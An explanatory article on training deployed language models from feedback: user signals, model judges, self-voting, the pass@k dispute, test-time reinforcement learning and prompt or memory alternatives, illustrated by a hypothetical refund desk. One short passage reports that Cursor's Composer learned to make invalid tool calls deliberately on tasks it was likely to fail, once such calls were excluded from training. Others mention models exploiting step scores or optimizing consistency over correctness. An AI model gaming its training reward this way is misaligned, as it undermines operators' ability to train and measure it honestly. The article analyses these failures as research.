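User behaviour can provide a reward within seconds. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open copy of Cursor's method for code suggestions. A suggestion counts as accepted if the programmer presses Tab, and as rejected if the programmer makes another edit or ten seconds pass. This rule records a rejection even if the programmer reads the suggestion for eleven seconds and then types the same code.

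For Composer, Cursor's model for longer coding tasks, Jackson and colleagues track whether an edit stays in the code and whether the user sends a dissatisfied follow-up. An edit that stays can still contain a bug that nobody has noticed. The feedback usually arrives within an hour, but it is so noisy that training needs large batches. The researchers expect longer tasks to produce less frequent but better feedback, because the user will be judging a finished result.

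Follow-up messages carry more detail than a keypress, but the detail is hard to use. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) tested training on the content of users' feedback as well as whether it was positive or negative. Adding the content helped on short test questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

People are also often polite when an assistant fails, which can make a failure look like a success. In one of Kongsilp's experiments, a small frozen model read simulated shoppers' reactions and decided which attempts had succeeded. Three of five runs collapsed after first-night training on one to three attempts in which the shopper had thanked the assistant for trying and left. A later version first checked whether the shopper had clearly judged the result. It mistook 1.0% of reactions in which shoppers gave up or politely complained for success, down from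 15.8%, but recognized only 59% of plain acceptances, down from 70%.

Interpreting users' replies more accurately can't supply information that the users never had. Kongsilp also tested the loop on simulated airline and retail customers who could not see the company's database. The reader understood these customers correctly, but 80% of the conversations it accepted as successes were failures. In one, the customer replied "C'est parfait" even though the agent had not completed the request to cancel all upcoming flights.

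### What users say when asked

A star rating or a thumbs-up already gives a number to use as the reward, and it arrives when the conversation ends or soon after. But ratings are hard to get. Fin says that scoring every conversation automatically covers five times as many conversations as customer surveys do, which would mean that surveys cover about a fifth of them. The customers who answer may not be typical, and people can give high ratings to replies that flatter them. A rating also doesn't reflect anything the customer can't check, such as whether a refund followed the shop's rules.

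Kongsilp tested an idealized version in which a fixed rule read the shopper's stated verdict without error. The rule never accepted a failed attempt, but it yielded at most seven attempts to learn from in each two-week run, while the shop's own score typically supplied about 250. Three of the five runs reached scores of 54 to 61, and the other two ended between 14 and 19. A system can learn a simple routine from very few examples when the feedback is accurate, provided it gets those examples.

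### Another model's judgement

A *model judge* is a language model that scores an output against a *rubric*, a written list of criteria. It can grade every output within seconds, including open-ended ones that no test can check. It is harder than it looks to establish how closely its scores match people's.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on about 541,000 judgements. They argue that the usual measure, the percentage of cases where judge and person agree, is misleading because some agreement happens by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

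κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases where the judge and the person agree, and p_e is the share where they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. On MT-Bench, a set of paired chat answers compared by experts, a judge with 85% agreement had a kappa of only about 0.48. Chance agreement doesn't seem to explain the whole gap, since with two equally common verdicts p_e would be 0.5 and kappa would be 0.70. The rest probably comes from ties, because the 85% leaves out pairs that the experts called equal.

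A judge that does well on one kind of task may do poorly on another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th of the 21 judges on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench, whose items have objectively correct answers. The judges' kappa on JudgeBench ranged from 0.27 to 0.88. The order of the answers also swayed some judges. Qwen 3 8B chose the answer in one of the two positions about 69% of the time, while an unbiased judge would have chosen each equally often. The judges showed almost none of the preference for longer answers that was a well-known fault in 2023.

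Simple yes-or-no criteria seem to help judges agree with people. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared the judge it used in reinforcement learning with two people on 664 rubric items and found 89.3% agreement, with a kappa of 0.76. On legal questions, *LexRubric* (2026) found 79.4% agreement between a judge and experts, with a kappa of 0.59.

Human reviewers also disagree with each other. In *BenGER* (2026), their marks for a single answer to a German legal problem typically spanned 24 points, while a judge's average mark was within 0.01 points of theirs. The judge's marks tracked the reviewers' less closely when a model had written the answer, which is more worrying for a self-improvement loop because all its outputs are model-written. On whether the result was correct, the correlation was 0.76 for human-written answers and 0.62 for model-written ones.

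Making judges more consistent doesn't fix this. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites two small judges whose scores were highly repeatable but only weakly related to people's scores. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying a rubric without human labels made judges agree more with each other, but not with people. Some human labels are necessary, though perhaps not many at first. Cappelli uses 10 to 20 human examples to refine a judge's instructions, and trains a separate reward model once thousands are available. The refund shop could start by running its judge on the 300 requests a supervisor has already decided.

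### The model's agreement with itself

Without any outside signal, a program can ask the model the same question eight times and reward the answers that match the most common one, or it can have the model grade its own attempts. Both methods need only computing time, and both miss any mistake the model makes consistently. If the refund assistant misreads the 30-day limit in six of eight drafts, matching the most common answer gives the six wrong drafts a score of 1 and the two right ones a score of 0.

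In Kongsilp's simulated shop, a model that graded itself learned almost as fast as one trained on the shop's score, reaching 55 by day 7, but it fell to 27 by day 14. Between 17% and 47% of the attempts that self-grading models accepted were failures, which may explain the decline. However, the self-grading runs also allowed retries, unlike the runs that used the shop's score, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of self-grading.

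### Three scores for the same refunds

Suppose the refund shop scores each of four drafts in three ways: how much of the draft the clerk keeps, whether the ticket stays closed for 14 days, and how a model judge rates the draft after reading it with the order and the refund rules.

| Draft | Clerk | Ticket | Judge | Right result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offers $40 for the cracked blender, and the clerk rewrites the last sentence | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
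| Offers cash for a gift-card purchase, and a tired clerk approves it | 1 | 1 | 0 | No |
| Correctly refuses a refund after 34 days, and the customer writes back to argue | 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| Correctly promises $40, but the payment fails and the customer returns on day 8 | 1 | 0 | 1 | No |

The clerk's score is lowest for the blender draft, even though that draft was fine, and the closed ticket rewards the cash refund because the customer was happy to get it. Averaging the signals would help with some errors, but no weighting can separate the last two drafts, because they match on all three scores. The shop needs to check whether the money moved, which can be done automatically in seconds.

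### What should a rejection cost?

Once the operator has chosen a signal, it still has to decide what each result is worth. Jackson and colleagues explain this choice with a simplified reward for Cursor's Tab model: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If a suggestion has a probability p of being accepted, the expected reward for showing it is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

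This is above zero exactly when p is greater than 0.25, so a model that maximizes the reward will show a suggestion only if its chance of acceptance exceeds 25%. More generally, if acceptance earns a and rejection costs b, the expected reward is ap − b(1 − p), and showing the suggestion pays when

p > b / (a + b)

| Accepted | Rejected | Show if the chance exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.90 | −0.10 | 10% |
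| 0.75 | −0.25 | 25% |
| 0.50 | −0.50 | 50% |
| 0.15 | −0.85 | 85% |

With no penalty for rejection, the model should always suggest something. Only the ratio of the reward for acceptance to the penalty for rejection affects the threshold, so rewards of 3 and −1 also give 25%. If a good draft saves the refund clerk one minute and a bad one wastes three, the threshold should be 3 / (1 + 3), or 75%.

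The same rule can teach a model to admit that it doesn't know an answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty of t / (1 − t) for a mistake, so answering is worthwhile only if the model's confidence is above t. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) trains models with a rule of this kind, but stresses that the rule provides an incentive and does not guarantee that the model knows its true probability of being right.

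An alternative is to leave the model unchanged and filter its output. According to Jackson and colleagues, GitHub Copilot, a rival coding assistant, used a small separate model with 11 inputs to score each situation and showed nothing if the score was below 15%. Cursor preferred to train Tab itself, which already had a detailed representation of the code. Unlike the example, Tab's actual reward also accounts for the size of a suggestion and for jumps to other parts of the code.

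### Feedback from some users on some outputs

When Tab's model shows nothing, it gets a reward of 0, and the operator doesn't learn whether the programmer would have accepted the suggestion. If the model wrongly estimates that its suggestions in some programming language fall below the threshold, it will stop showing them, and there will be no new data to correct the error. The operator can prevent this by occasionally showing a suggestion that the model would have held back.

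Discarding outputs before training also creates a loophole. Cursor once left invalid tool calls out of Composer's training data, and Jackson and colleagues report that the model learned to make them deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail.

Even among outputs that people see, some attract more feedback than others. In *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) treat a positive signal, such as copying an answer, as requiring both that the user liked the answer and that the user was inclined to act. People often copy a good factual answer into a document but rarely copy a good conversational reply.

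Suppose the refund shop puts a "helpful" button under its replies and tries two styles on 1,000 customers each. The short reply leaves the button in view, while the detailed one pushes it off the screen, so the detailed style can rank lower even if more customers find it helpful.

| | Short reply | Detailed reply |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied customers | 600 | 800 |
| Share of them who press the button | 50% | 20% |
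| Presses recorded | 300 | 160 |

The detailed reply satisfies more customers, but a loop that counts silence as failure will train the assistant to write short replies. If the shop knew what share of satisfied customers press the button after each kind of reply, it could divide the number of presses by that share to recover the number of satisfied customers: 300 / 0.5 = 600 for the short reply and 160 / 0.2 = 800 for the detailed one. It could estimate these shares by phoning a random sample of customers.

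Wang and colleagues instead train one estimator for whether a user likes a response and another for whether the user will give feedback. They simulated missing feedback by hiding labels in data where the true preferences were known. Their method explained 79% of the variation in true preferences on a dataset about the safety of answers and 31% on one about helpfulness, compared with 55% and 12% when they treated silence as dislike. The method is unbiased only if its estimates of who is silent and why are correct, which an operator with real logs can't easily verify.

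### One outcome after fifty steps

Suppose the refund assistant takes fifty steps to settle a complaint. At step 3 it opens the wrong order, but the other 49 steps are sensible given the information it had. The customer gets the wrong refund, so the reward is 0. Working out which steps caused the failure is the problem of *credit assignment*.

When a fifty-step attempt fails, GRPO and similar methods discourage all fifty steps equally. The sensible steps recover only because they also appear in successful attempts, and it takes many attempts for the effects to average out. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on this problem, reports that agents' attempts now run from 10 to more than 100 turns. In one software-engineering setup, attempts averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens.

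The opposite problem is that a successful attempt can contain mistakes that barely affect the final reward. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* gives the example of a model that calls a tool that does not exist, gets an error message and carries on with hundreds of valid calls. Cursor applies self-distillation to the faulty turn alone, with a list of the available tools as the feedback. The model still learns from the rest of the attempt through the overall reward.

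This works only if something can find the faulty turn. One option is to use a judge. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, the judge and the human checkers picked the same step 80.7% of the time when both named one. *Process reward models* go further and score every step. But *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) concludes that their advantage in reinforcement learning is unclear, because step scores are noisier and a model can learn to exploit them. Another approach, *Self-Credit* (2026), has the model cite the turns that mattered when it summarizes its progress. A program compares the cited actions in successful and failed attempts at the same task and gives those turns more weight. This outperformed the strongest existing methods on search and research tasks, but it needs several attempts at the same task, which a live customer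 doesn't provide.

The most reliable way to measure a step's contribution is to restore the exact situation before it, try a different action, and let the attempt continue under the same conditions. The average difference in reward is the credit for that step. Zhang shows that sometimes no text log, however long, can replace this experiment. Suppose the assistant asks for a photo only when a fraud warning appears on a screen the log doesn't record, and every case ends well. The log would look the same whether the photo requests were preventing losses or putting honest customers at risk of a wrong refusal. The shop would have to vary the photo requests deliberately to find out which was true.

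## Can a model learn more from its own outputs than it already knows?

When the refund shop trains its assistant on the assistant's own drafts, all the training text comes from the model being trained. The data-processing inequality, a result in information theory, implies that no procedure working only on a model's outputs can add information the model lacked. Yet models do improve this way, and Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) examine how this is possible in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*.

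Training may bring out knowledge that the model already has but its usual replies don't reflect. The scores may also carry new information. The clerk's verdict on a draft depends on the order records and the refund rules, so it can reflect facts the model didn't have. But if the clerk rejects one draft in twenty, a week's 3,500 yes-or-no verdicts contain at most about 1,000 bits, as much as a 125-character text message. That may be enough to correct a model's habits, but not to teach it a new subject.

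### Checking an answer and producing one

It is often easier to recognize a right answer than to find one. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure this difference as the *generation-verification gap*. For a model f and a verifier g,

gap(f, g) = J(f filtered by g) − J(f)

where J(f) is the average true score of the model's answers, and J(f filtered by g) is the average after keeping only the answers that the verifier approves. In self-improvement without outside help, f and g are the same model.

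Suppose a model gives the right refund amount 30% of the time, and a verifier approves 90% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it approves 27 right ones and 14 wrong ones. The approved answers are therefore right 66% of the time, a gap of 36 points over the model's unfiltered accuracy. Adding a second check with the same error rates but independent mistakes would raise the accuracy of the approved answers to 90%. If the verifier approved wrong answers at the same rate as right ones, the gap would be zero.

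Voting, which takes the most common answer, can do even better without any verifier. Suppose each attempt has a 30% chance of giving the right amount and a 10% chance of giving each of seven wrong ones. In 64 attempts, the right amount appears about 19 times and each wrong one about 6 times, so the vote is right about 97% of the time. But voting can do worse than a single attempt when many attempts give the same wrong answer. If 40% of the attempts give one wrong amount and another 30% are scattered over other wrong amounts, the vote is right only about 17% of the time.

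Voting and checking both need several attempts per request. The point of training on the winning answers is to get similar reliability from one attempt. Song and colleagues express the result as

J(new model) − J(old model) ≥ gap − ε

where ε is whatever the training fails to copy. Their framework therefore needs a model whose answers vary in quality, a verifier that can tell the better ones apart, and a training method that reproduces the filtered answers faithfully.

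They measured the gap on open models from 2023 and 2024 by having each model answer every question 128 times and grade its own answers. On maths problems, the gap was zero or negative for small models such as Llama-2 7B under nearly every grading method. On trivia questions, it stayed below one point at every model size tested, presumably because a model that hasn't learned a fact can't check it either.

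Checking a completed Sudoku grid is far easier than filling one in, but that helps only if the model can do the checking. Even on four-by-four puzzles, only the largest models benefited from filtering their own answers. Filtering raised the accuracy of Qwen-2 with 72 billion weights from 8.8% to 25.8%, while the 7-billion version did not improve.

Repeating the cycle stopped working within two or three rounds, as the gap fell almost to zero at about the same rate for models with 7 billion and 72 billion weights. Some of the first-round improvement in the smaller models came only from putting answers in the required format. A larger verifier widened the gap, which supports Keeta's decision to have an outside model find its assistant's failures.

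### Sharpening

Huang and colleagues describe self-training without outside feedback as *sharpening*, which means shifting a model towards the replies it is most certain of. They write r_self(y | x) for a *self-reward*, any measure of the model's certainty about a reply y to a request x that comes from the model alone. A sharpened model approximately returns

argmax_y r_self(y | x)

that is, the reply with the highest self-reward. The simplest choice is r_self(y | x) = log π_base(y | x), where π_base(y | x) is the probability that the base model gives to the complete reply.

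A model may not return its most probable reply, because it writes one token at a time. Suppose the refund assistant starts with "Yes" 55% of the time and "No" 45% of the time. After "Yes" it is equally likely to give any of five justifications, so each complete reply has a probability of 11%. After "No" it cites the 30-day limit nine times out of ten, so that reply has a probability of about 40%. Choosing the most probable word at each step produces a "Yes", although the most probable complete reply is a "No". Finding the most probable complete reply is computationally intractable in the worst case, but calculating the probability of any given reply is easy.

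To test the idea, Huang and colleagues drew 50 replies to each question and kept the most probable one. Across seven models and six tasks, this often beat choosing the most probable token at each step. Fine-tuning on the selected replies then gave some of the models a lasting improvement. This is consistent with the data-processing inequality, because training adds no information and only removes the need to search each time.

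Sharpening helps only when a model is more confident in correct replies than in wrong ones, and it makes a confidently wrong model worse. Huang and colleagues also prove that the fine-tuning version depends on *coverage*: the base model must already give enough probability to good replies. In their theory, reinforcement learning can avoid this requirement by deliberately exploring unusual replies.

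### The pass@k dispute

If reinforcement learning only sharpens a model, the trained version should solve nothing that the base model couldn't solve with enough attempts. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this with *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. For a problem that the model solves with probability p,

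pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

so a model that is right 30% of the time has a pass@8 of 94%. Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k for large k, as in this invented case with two problems.

| | Base model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of solving problem A | 30% | 90% |
| Chance of solving problem B | 1% | 0% |
| Average pass@1 | 15.5% | 45% |
| Average pass@256 | 96% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in maths, programming and visual reasoning. In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. On the Minerva maths test, a base model with 32 billion weights beat its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts. The base model was also likely to produce solutions like the trained model's. To rule out lucky guesses, the researchers read the base model's solutions to 25 school maths problems it rarely solved,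 and found at least one sound derivation for 24. Training on solutions from a stronger model, by contrast, raised pass@k at every k. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) likewise found that reinforcement learning lost more solvable questions than it gained.

A refund desk sends one reply, so pass@1 is the figure that matters, and raising it from 26% to 42% would be a large improvement even if pass@256 fell. The dispute is about how much such a loop can improve a model.

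Counterexamples soon appeared. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a model with 4 billion weights had a pass@128 of 0% on a family of puzzles, and reinforcement learning in stages brought it to 100%. *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025) describes a model that never solved two-turn mazes in up to 512 attempts, but solved them about 10% of the time after training.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that a falling average pass@256 (the chance that at least one of 256 attempts succeeds) can hide newly solved problems. If a model solves a problem once in eight training attempts, its chance of success per attempt is probably near 1/8, which puts its pass@256 at almost exactly 100%. More training on that problem can barely raise pass@256, but it can make the model's answers less varied and eliminate rare solutions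 to other problems. They followed problems that the base model had failed 256 times and found that some became solvable during ordinary training, while the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of others.

They then gave nearly all the training weight to problems with no successes in eight attempts, pushing the model away from its failed answers. Pass@256 on the AIME 2025 maths competition rose from 53.3% to 63.3%, compared with 46.7% after ordinary GRPO. But that gain is three problems out of 30, and on three other tests the method beat the base model by less than half a point. This is decent evidence that the decline can be avoided, but weak evidence that the model gained new ability.

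### How much success does training need to start from?

In later experiments, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026, *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*) rewarded models for producing one exact film quotation. They varied the starting point by making versions of each model that were initially more or less likely to produce it.

In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) taught small models two operations on five-digit strings: moving the first digit to the end, and adding three to the first digit. The test problems required chains of two to four operations. Some models also saw worked examples of such chains before reinforcement learning. The table gives single-attempt success rates in per cent.

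| Task | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film quotation | Qwen3-1.7B, quotation suppressed | 0 | 0 |
| | Qwen3-1.7B, unmodified | 0.48 | 10.0 |
| | Qwen2-7B, unmodified | 3.52 | 99.9 |
| | Qwen3-1.7B, trained on the quotation first | 14.04 | 98.7 |
| Chained operations | Qwen3-1.7B, no worked chains | 0 | 0 |
| | Qwen3-1.7B, 100 worked chains | 6.4 | 45.2 |
| | Qwen3-1.7B, 300 worked chains | 75.1 | 98.8 |

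The model with no worked chains could carry out each operation perfectly, but it never combined them correctly, so there were no successes to reinforce. One of Qu's other models, Gemma-3-1B, also started at zero on the test problems but reached 47.6%. It had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. Even very rare successes can be enough if they occur during training.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning creates new solutions by making the individual steps more reliable. If a task has ten independent steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it completes the task about once in 1,000 attempts. If training raises the success rate of each step to 95%, the model completes the task about 60% of the time. Whether this counts as a new ability or an improved old one depends partly on how "new ability" is defined.

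When successes are missing, the operator can supply outside help. In another experiment, Clay and colleagues trained a model on one competition maths problem that it solved 3.9% of the time. A pass-or-fail reward raised the success rate to 10.2%. Partial credit for reaching any of five intermediate results raised it to 92.2%, although someone had to know those results in advance.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) combines reinforcement learning with solutions from a teacher. In each of three rounds, the researchers found 20 problems near the limit of the model's ability, fine-tuned it on the teacher's solutions, and then continued with reinforcement learning. Average pass@256 across five models was 9.8 points higher than the base models', whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. This suggests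 that training can expand the range of problems a model can solve, but it doesn't show that a model can do this without outside information.

### Rewarding the majority answer

All the experiments in this dispute scored the model against known answers. *Test-time reinforcement learning* (TTRL), which Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *TTRL*, works without them. TTRL has the model answer each question 64 times, rewards the attempts that match the most common answer, and trains the model on 32 of the attempts with GRPO. The training questions are the test questions themselves, without their answers.

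The improvements were large on maths, as these single-attempt accuracies show.

| Model | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | AIME 2024 | 12.9% | 40.2% |
| | MATH-500 | 46.7% | 83.4% |
| | GPQA (graduate-level science) | 29.1% | 27.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | AIME 2024 | 4.6% | 10.0% |
| | MATH-500 | 48.6% | 63.7% |

The trained models could also beat the original model's majority vote, which one might expect to be the limit. As a model improves, its votes become more accurate and provide better labels for the next update. Zuo and colleagues also found that training on one test improved results on the others, so the model wasn't only memorizing that test's answers.

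Some of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's improvement under TTRL may have little to do with voting. Clay and colleagues reproduced an earlier finding that the model can improve at maths even with random rewards, provided it trains on a narrow set of maths questions. The same training cut OLMo 3's score on school maths problems from 86% to about 32%. Llama's smaller gains are probably a better guide to what voting adds.

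Training on votes can also entrench a shared mistake. If 40% of the attempts make the same mistake and 30% are correct, the mistake wins the vote, and GRPO gives each copy of it an advantage of about +1.22 and each correct attempt −0.82. Training then makes the mistake more common, so it wins the next vote by a larger margin. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this cycle and proposes checking answers with a tool before the vote so that a common mistake can be outvoted.

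*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) reports that training on the model's agreement with itself at first worked about as well as training on correct answers. Over a longer run, the model began to optimize consistency at the expense of correctness, with a risk of complete collapse, because the easiest way to get a perfect reward is to give the same answer every time. *Co-rewarding* (2025) describes the same failure and makes training more stable by taking the reward from a source other than the current model's own vote. Kongsilp's self-grading shopping assistant followed a similar course.

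*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* suggests remedies such as stopping early and choosing the training questions carefully. But the reward can't show when to stop, because it stays high as accuracy falls. To notice the decline, an operator needs some outside check, at least a small set of questions with known answers.

### One problem with an outside score

An outside score can make training worthwhile even on a single problem. In this kind of *test-time training*, the model attempts one problem repeatedly, a program scores each attempt, and the scores are used to update the weights. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) uses reinforcement learning this way. The goal is one excellent solution, so it doesn't matter if the model gets worse at everything else.

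Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, tried a similar approach on 12 tasks from Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning competitions. They trained a Qwen model with 3 billion weights separately on each task. The model wrote a program, the system ran it, and the reward was the program's score on held-out data. A program that crashed received −10, plus 0.1 for each stage it had completed, such as loading the data.

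The small model's best solution beat the best from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model that was only prompted, on 8 of the 12 tasks. On a leaf classification task, its error score was 0.124, compared with 0.436 for Claude and 0.884 for the same small model without training. It did worse than Claude at matching phrases from patents, scoring 0.527 to Claude's 0.805. These figures are for the best of 128 programs. The reward also came from the held-out data used for the final score, so some of the gain may be specific to that data.

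Yang and colleagues chose only tasks on which the small model could already produce a valid entry. Training was biased towards programs that ran quickly, because those finished more often and so contributed more updates. In one task, uncorrected training settled on a method that ran in under a second and scored 0.64, although slower methods reached 0.65. The researchers fixed this by weighting each update in proportion to the program's running time.

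A majority vote could not have replaced the score in these experiments, because the aim is to find a program better than the model's usual answer, and the most common program is unlikely to be the best one.

### When should a narrow task improve?

A model should improve at a narrow task if it sometimes succeeds at it, the check catches mistakes that the model can't reliably catch itself, and similar cases come up often enough. The refund shop could test all three conditions before building a loop.

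The shop could start by running the base model 64 times on each of 100 old requests with known outcomes. If the model gets most requests right at least occasionally but never correctly handles an order with two discount codes, a pass-or-fail reward probably won't teach it to handle those orders, however long the loop runs. The shop should first write some worked examples. Qu's results suggest that a few hundred can be enough for a simple procedure, though refund rules may be harder to learn than operations on digits.

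Next, the shop could run its checker on the same drafts and count how many correct and incorrect ones it approves. A checker that compares drafts with the payment records can catch a wrong amount even if the model makes the same mistake every time. If the assistant grades its own drafts instead, the shop should expect a few rounds of improvement at most and stop when accuracy on the known cases levels off.

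The number of successes the model can learn from depends on how common each type of request is. At 500 requests a day, a type that makes up 1% of the total appears 35 times a week. If the model handles 5% of those correctly, the shop gets about two successes a week to learn from. At the same accuracy, a type that makes up 20% of requests would provide 35 a week. The shop could therefore train on its common cases within weeks, but it would do better to write examples for the rare ones or leave them to the clerk.

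## When is it better to change the model than its prompt or memory?

The refund shop could also leave the weights fixed and change the assistant's instructions, the past cases it imitates, its notes, or its tools. This is a direct alternative to a self-improvement loop because the assistant can still learn from its own scored drafts.

In published experiments, changing the model has sometimes worked better than changing its prompt or memory, and sometimes worse. The result seems to depend mostly on how capable the model is, how good the feedback is, and whether someone can put the lesson into words.

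### How GEPA rewrites a prompt

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that improves a prompt by trial and error. The program keeps a pool of candidate prompts, which starts with only the original, and repeats five steps.

1. Pick a prompt from the pool.
2. Run the system with that prompt on three training tasks. Record the reasoning, the tool calls, the scores and any written feedback, such as an error message.
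3. Have a language model read these records, work out which instructions led to the failures, and write a new prompt.
4. Run the new prompt on the same three tasks, and discard it if the score doesn't improve.
5. Otherwise, score it on a larger validation set and add it to the pool.

When the budget runs out, the program returns the prompt with the best average on the validation set.

If step one always picks the prompt with the best average score, the program tends to get stuck refining one idea. GEPA instead keeps any prompt that has the best score on at least one validation task, unless other prompts make it redundant, and picks among these at random. If one prompt leads on eight tasks and another on two, it picks the first 80% of the time. The second might be the only one that handles gift cards, and later prompts can build on it. Across four tasks, this rule raised the average score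 by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always picking the best prompt.

One of the original prompts contained only an instruction to produce a search query from a question and a summary of an earlier search's results. GEPA's version included an instruction to look for what was still missing. For instance, if the summary gave the population of a small parish and the question was about the wider region, the model was supposed to search for the region.

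Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO on Qwen3-8B. GRPO made 24,000 attempts at each task.

| Task | Original | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that need several documents (HotpotQA) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| Finding evidence for claims (HoVer) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| Protecting private details (PUPA) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| Following precise instructions (IFBench) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
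| Mixed maths (LiveBench-Math) | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| Competition maths (AIME 2025) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

GEPA used most of its attempts to test candidate prompts. It needed only 79 to 737 training attempts to find its best prompts, and the refund shop produces 737 drafts in a day and a half.

The comparison somewhat favors GEPA because the two methods didn't get the same information. On the document tasks, GEPA received a list of the documents that the system had failed to find, while GRPO received only a score. Part of GEPA's lead may therefore come from the written feedback, which self-distillation can also use to train weights. GRPO's run of 24,000 attempts was also short compared with others that Agrawal and colleagues cite, which used hundreds of thousands. They did check that the LoRA adapter wasn't limiting GRPO. Training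 all the weights on a simplified version of HoVer left a similar gap.

GRPO performed clearly better on competition maths. Instructions are probably of limited help when the problems are too hard for the model.

### Keeping what the prompt has learned

GEPA improves a prompt for one task at a time. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares eight methods on tasks that keep changing. Each method adapted Qwen3-8B to tool use, then financial questions, then biology questions, with 500 examples of each and no return to earlier tasks. GEPA raised accuracy on the financial questions by almost 40%, then lost nearly all of that gain while adapting the prompt to biology. Only a form of self-distillation finished at or above its starting level on all three tasks.

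This is a weakness of repeatedly rewriting one prompt, but an operator can often avoid it by keeping a separate prompt for each kind of work. The refund shop wouldn't use its refund instructions to write product descriptions. In the same experiments, self-distillation retained old knowledge well but struggled to replace facts that had changed. GRPO was better at replacing them, provided the reward was clean. If the shop cut its refund window from 30 days to 14, it would do better to edit the instructions than to train the old rule out of the model.

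### Learning rules from a bank's customers

A system can also leave its main prompt alone and build up a memory that it searches when needed. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) tested this on 97 simulated customer-service tasks at a bank. The agent talks to a customer played by another model, searches about 700 policy documents, and changes records in a database. It succeeds only if the final state of the database is exactly right.

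After each conversation, the agent writes one rule for its memory in the form "when this happens, do that". At the refund shop, a rule might be "when the customer paid with a gift card, issue store credit". In one version of the experiment, the agent learns only whether it succeeded. After a failure, it may record what to avoid but can't claim to know the right action. In the other version, it also receives the correct sequence of actions after a failure. The agent makes four passes through the 97 tasks.

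The table gives the average success rate over the four attempts.

| Condition | Mistral Large | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy search only | 6.4% | 24.8% |
| Memory, told only success or failure | 10.3% | – |
| Memory, given corrections | 17.0% | 39.7% |
| Memory built by the other model | 28.9% | 31.4% |

These averages include the first attempt, when the agent had no rule about the task. By the fourth attempt, with corrections, Mistral Large solved 23 of the 97 tasks and Sonnet solved 48. Corrections helped much more than verdicts alone. Of the 84 tasks that Mistral Large never solved without memory, it solved 22 at least once with corrections and 5 with verdicts alone.

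But when Mistral Large solved a task with the help of corrections, it solved the same task on the next attempt only 65% of the time, compared with 88% when it had learned from verdicts.

The bigger limitation is that each task came back three times, after the agent had seen the right answer. Tablan and colleagues reply that the simulated customer behaves differently each time, and that a memorized answer would be unlikely to help a different model. Both points are fair, but late in the first round, when the memory already held rules from most of the other tasks, first-attempt success was statistically no better than without memory. The rules helped with situations the agent had met before, and hardly at all with new ones. Tablan and colleagues attribute this to the benchmark, whose tasks have little in common. The feedback was also perfect, each condition ran only once, and all three researchers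 work for the company that makes the memory system.

The form of the memory also matters. In the test by Fallah and colleagues, putting past examples in the prompt didn't help. The examples were a raw log of attacks and outcomes, and the oldest entries were dropped whenever the prompt passed 20,000 tokens. The test therefore gives little evidence about whether a memory of well-written rules would help.

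### One piece of feedback per task

Tan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested both approaches on the same stream of tasks in *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience*. Their testbed, DEAL, gives an assistant 1,800 AI research tasks, such as checking a paper's claims against its code, or 2,000 office tasks, such as building a spreadsheet from company files. The assistant attempts each task once and receives one score and one comment from a simulated user. Before the next task, it may change its weights, its memory or the software around it.

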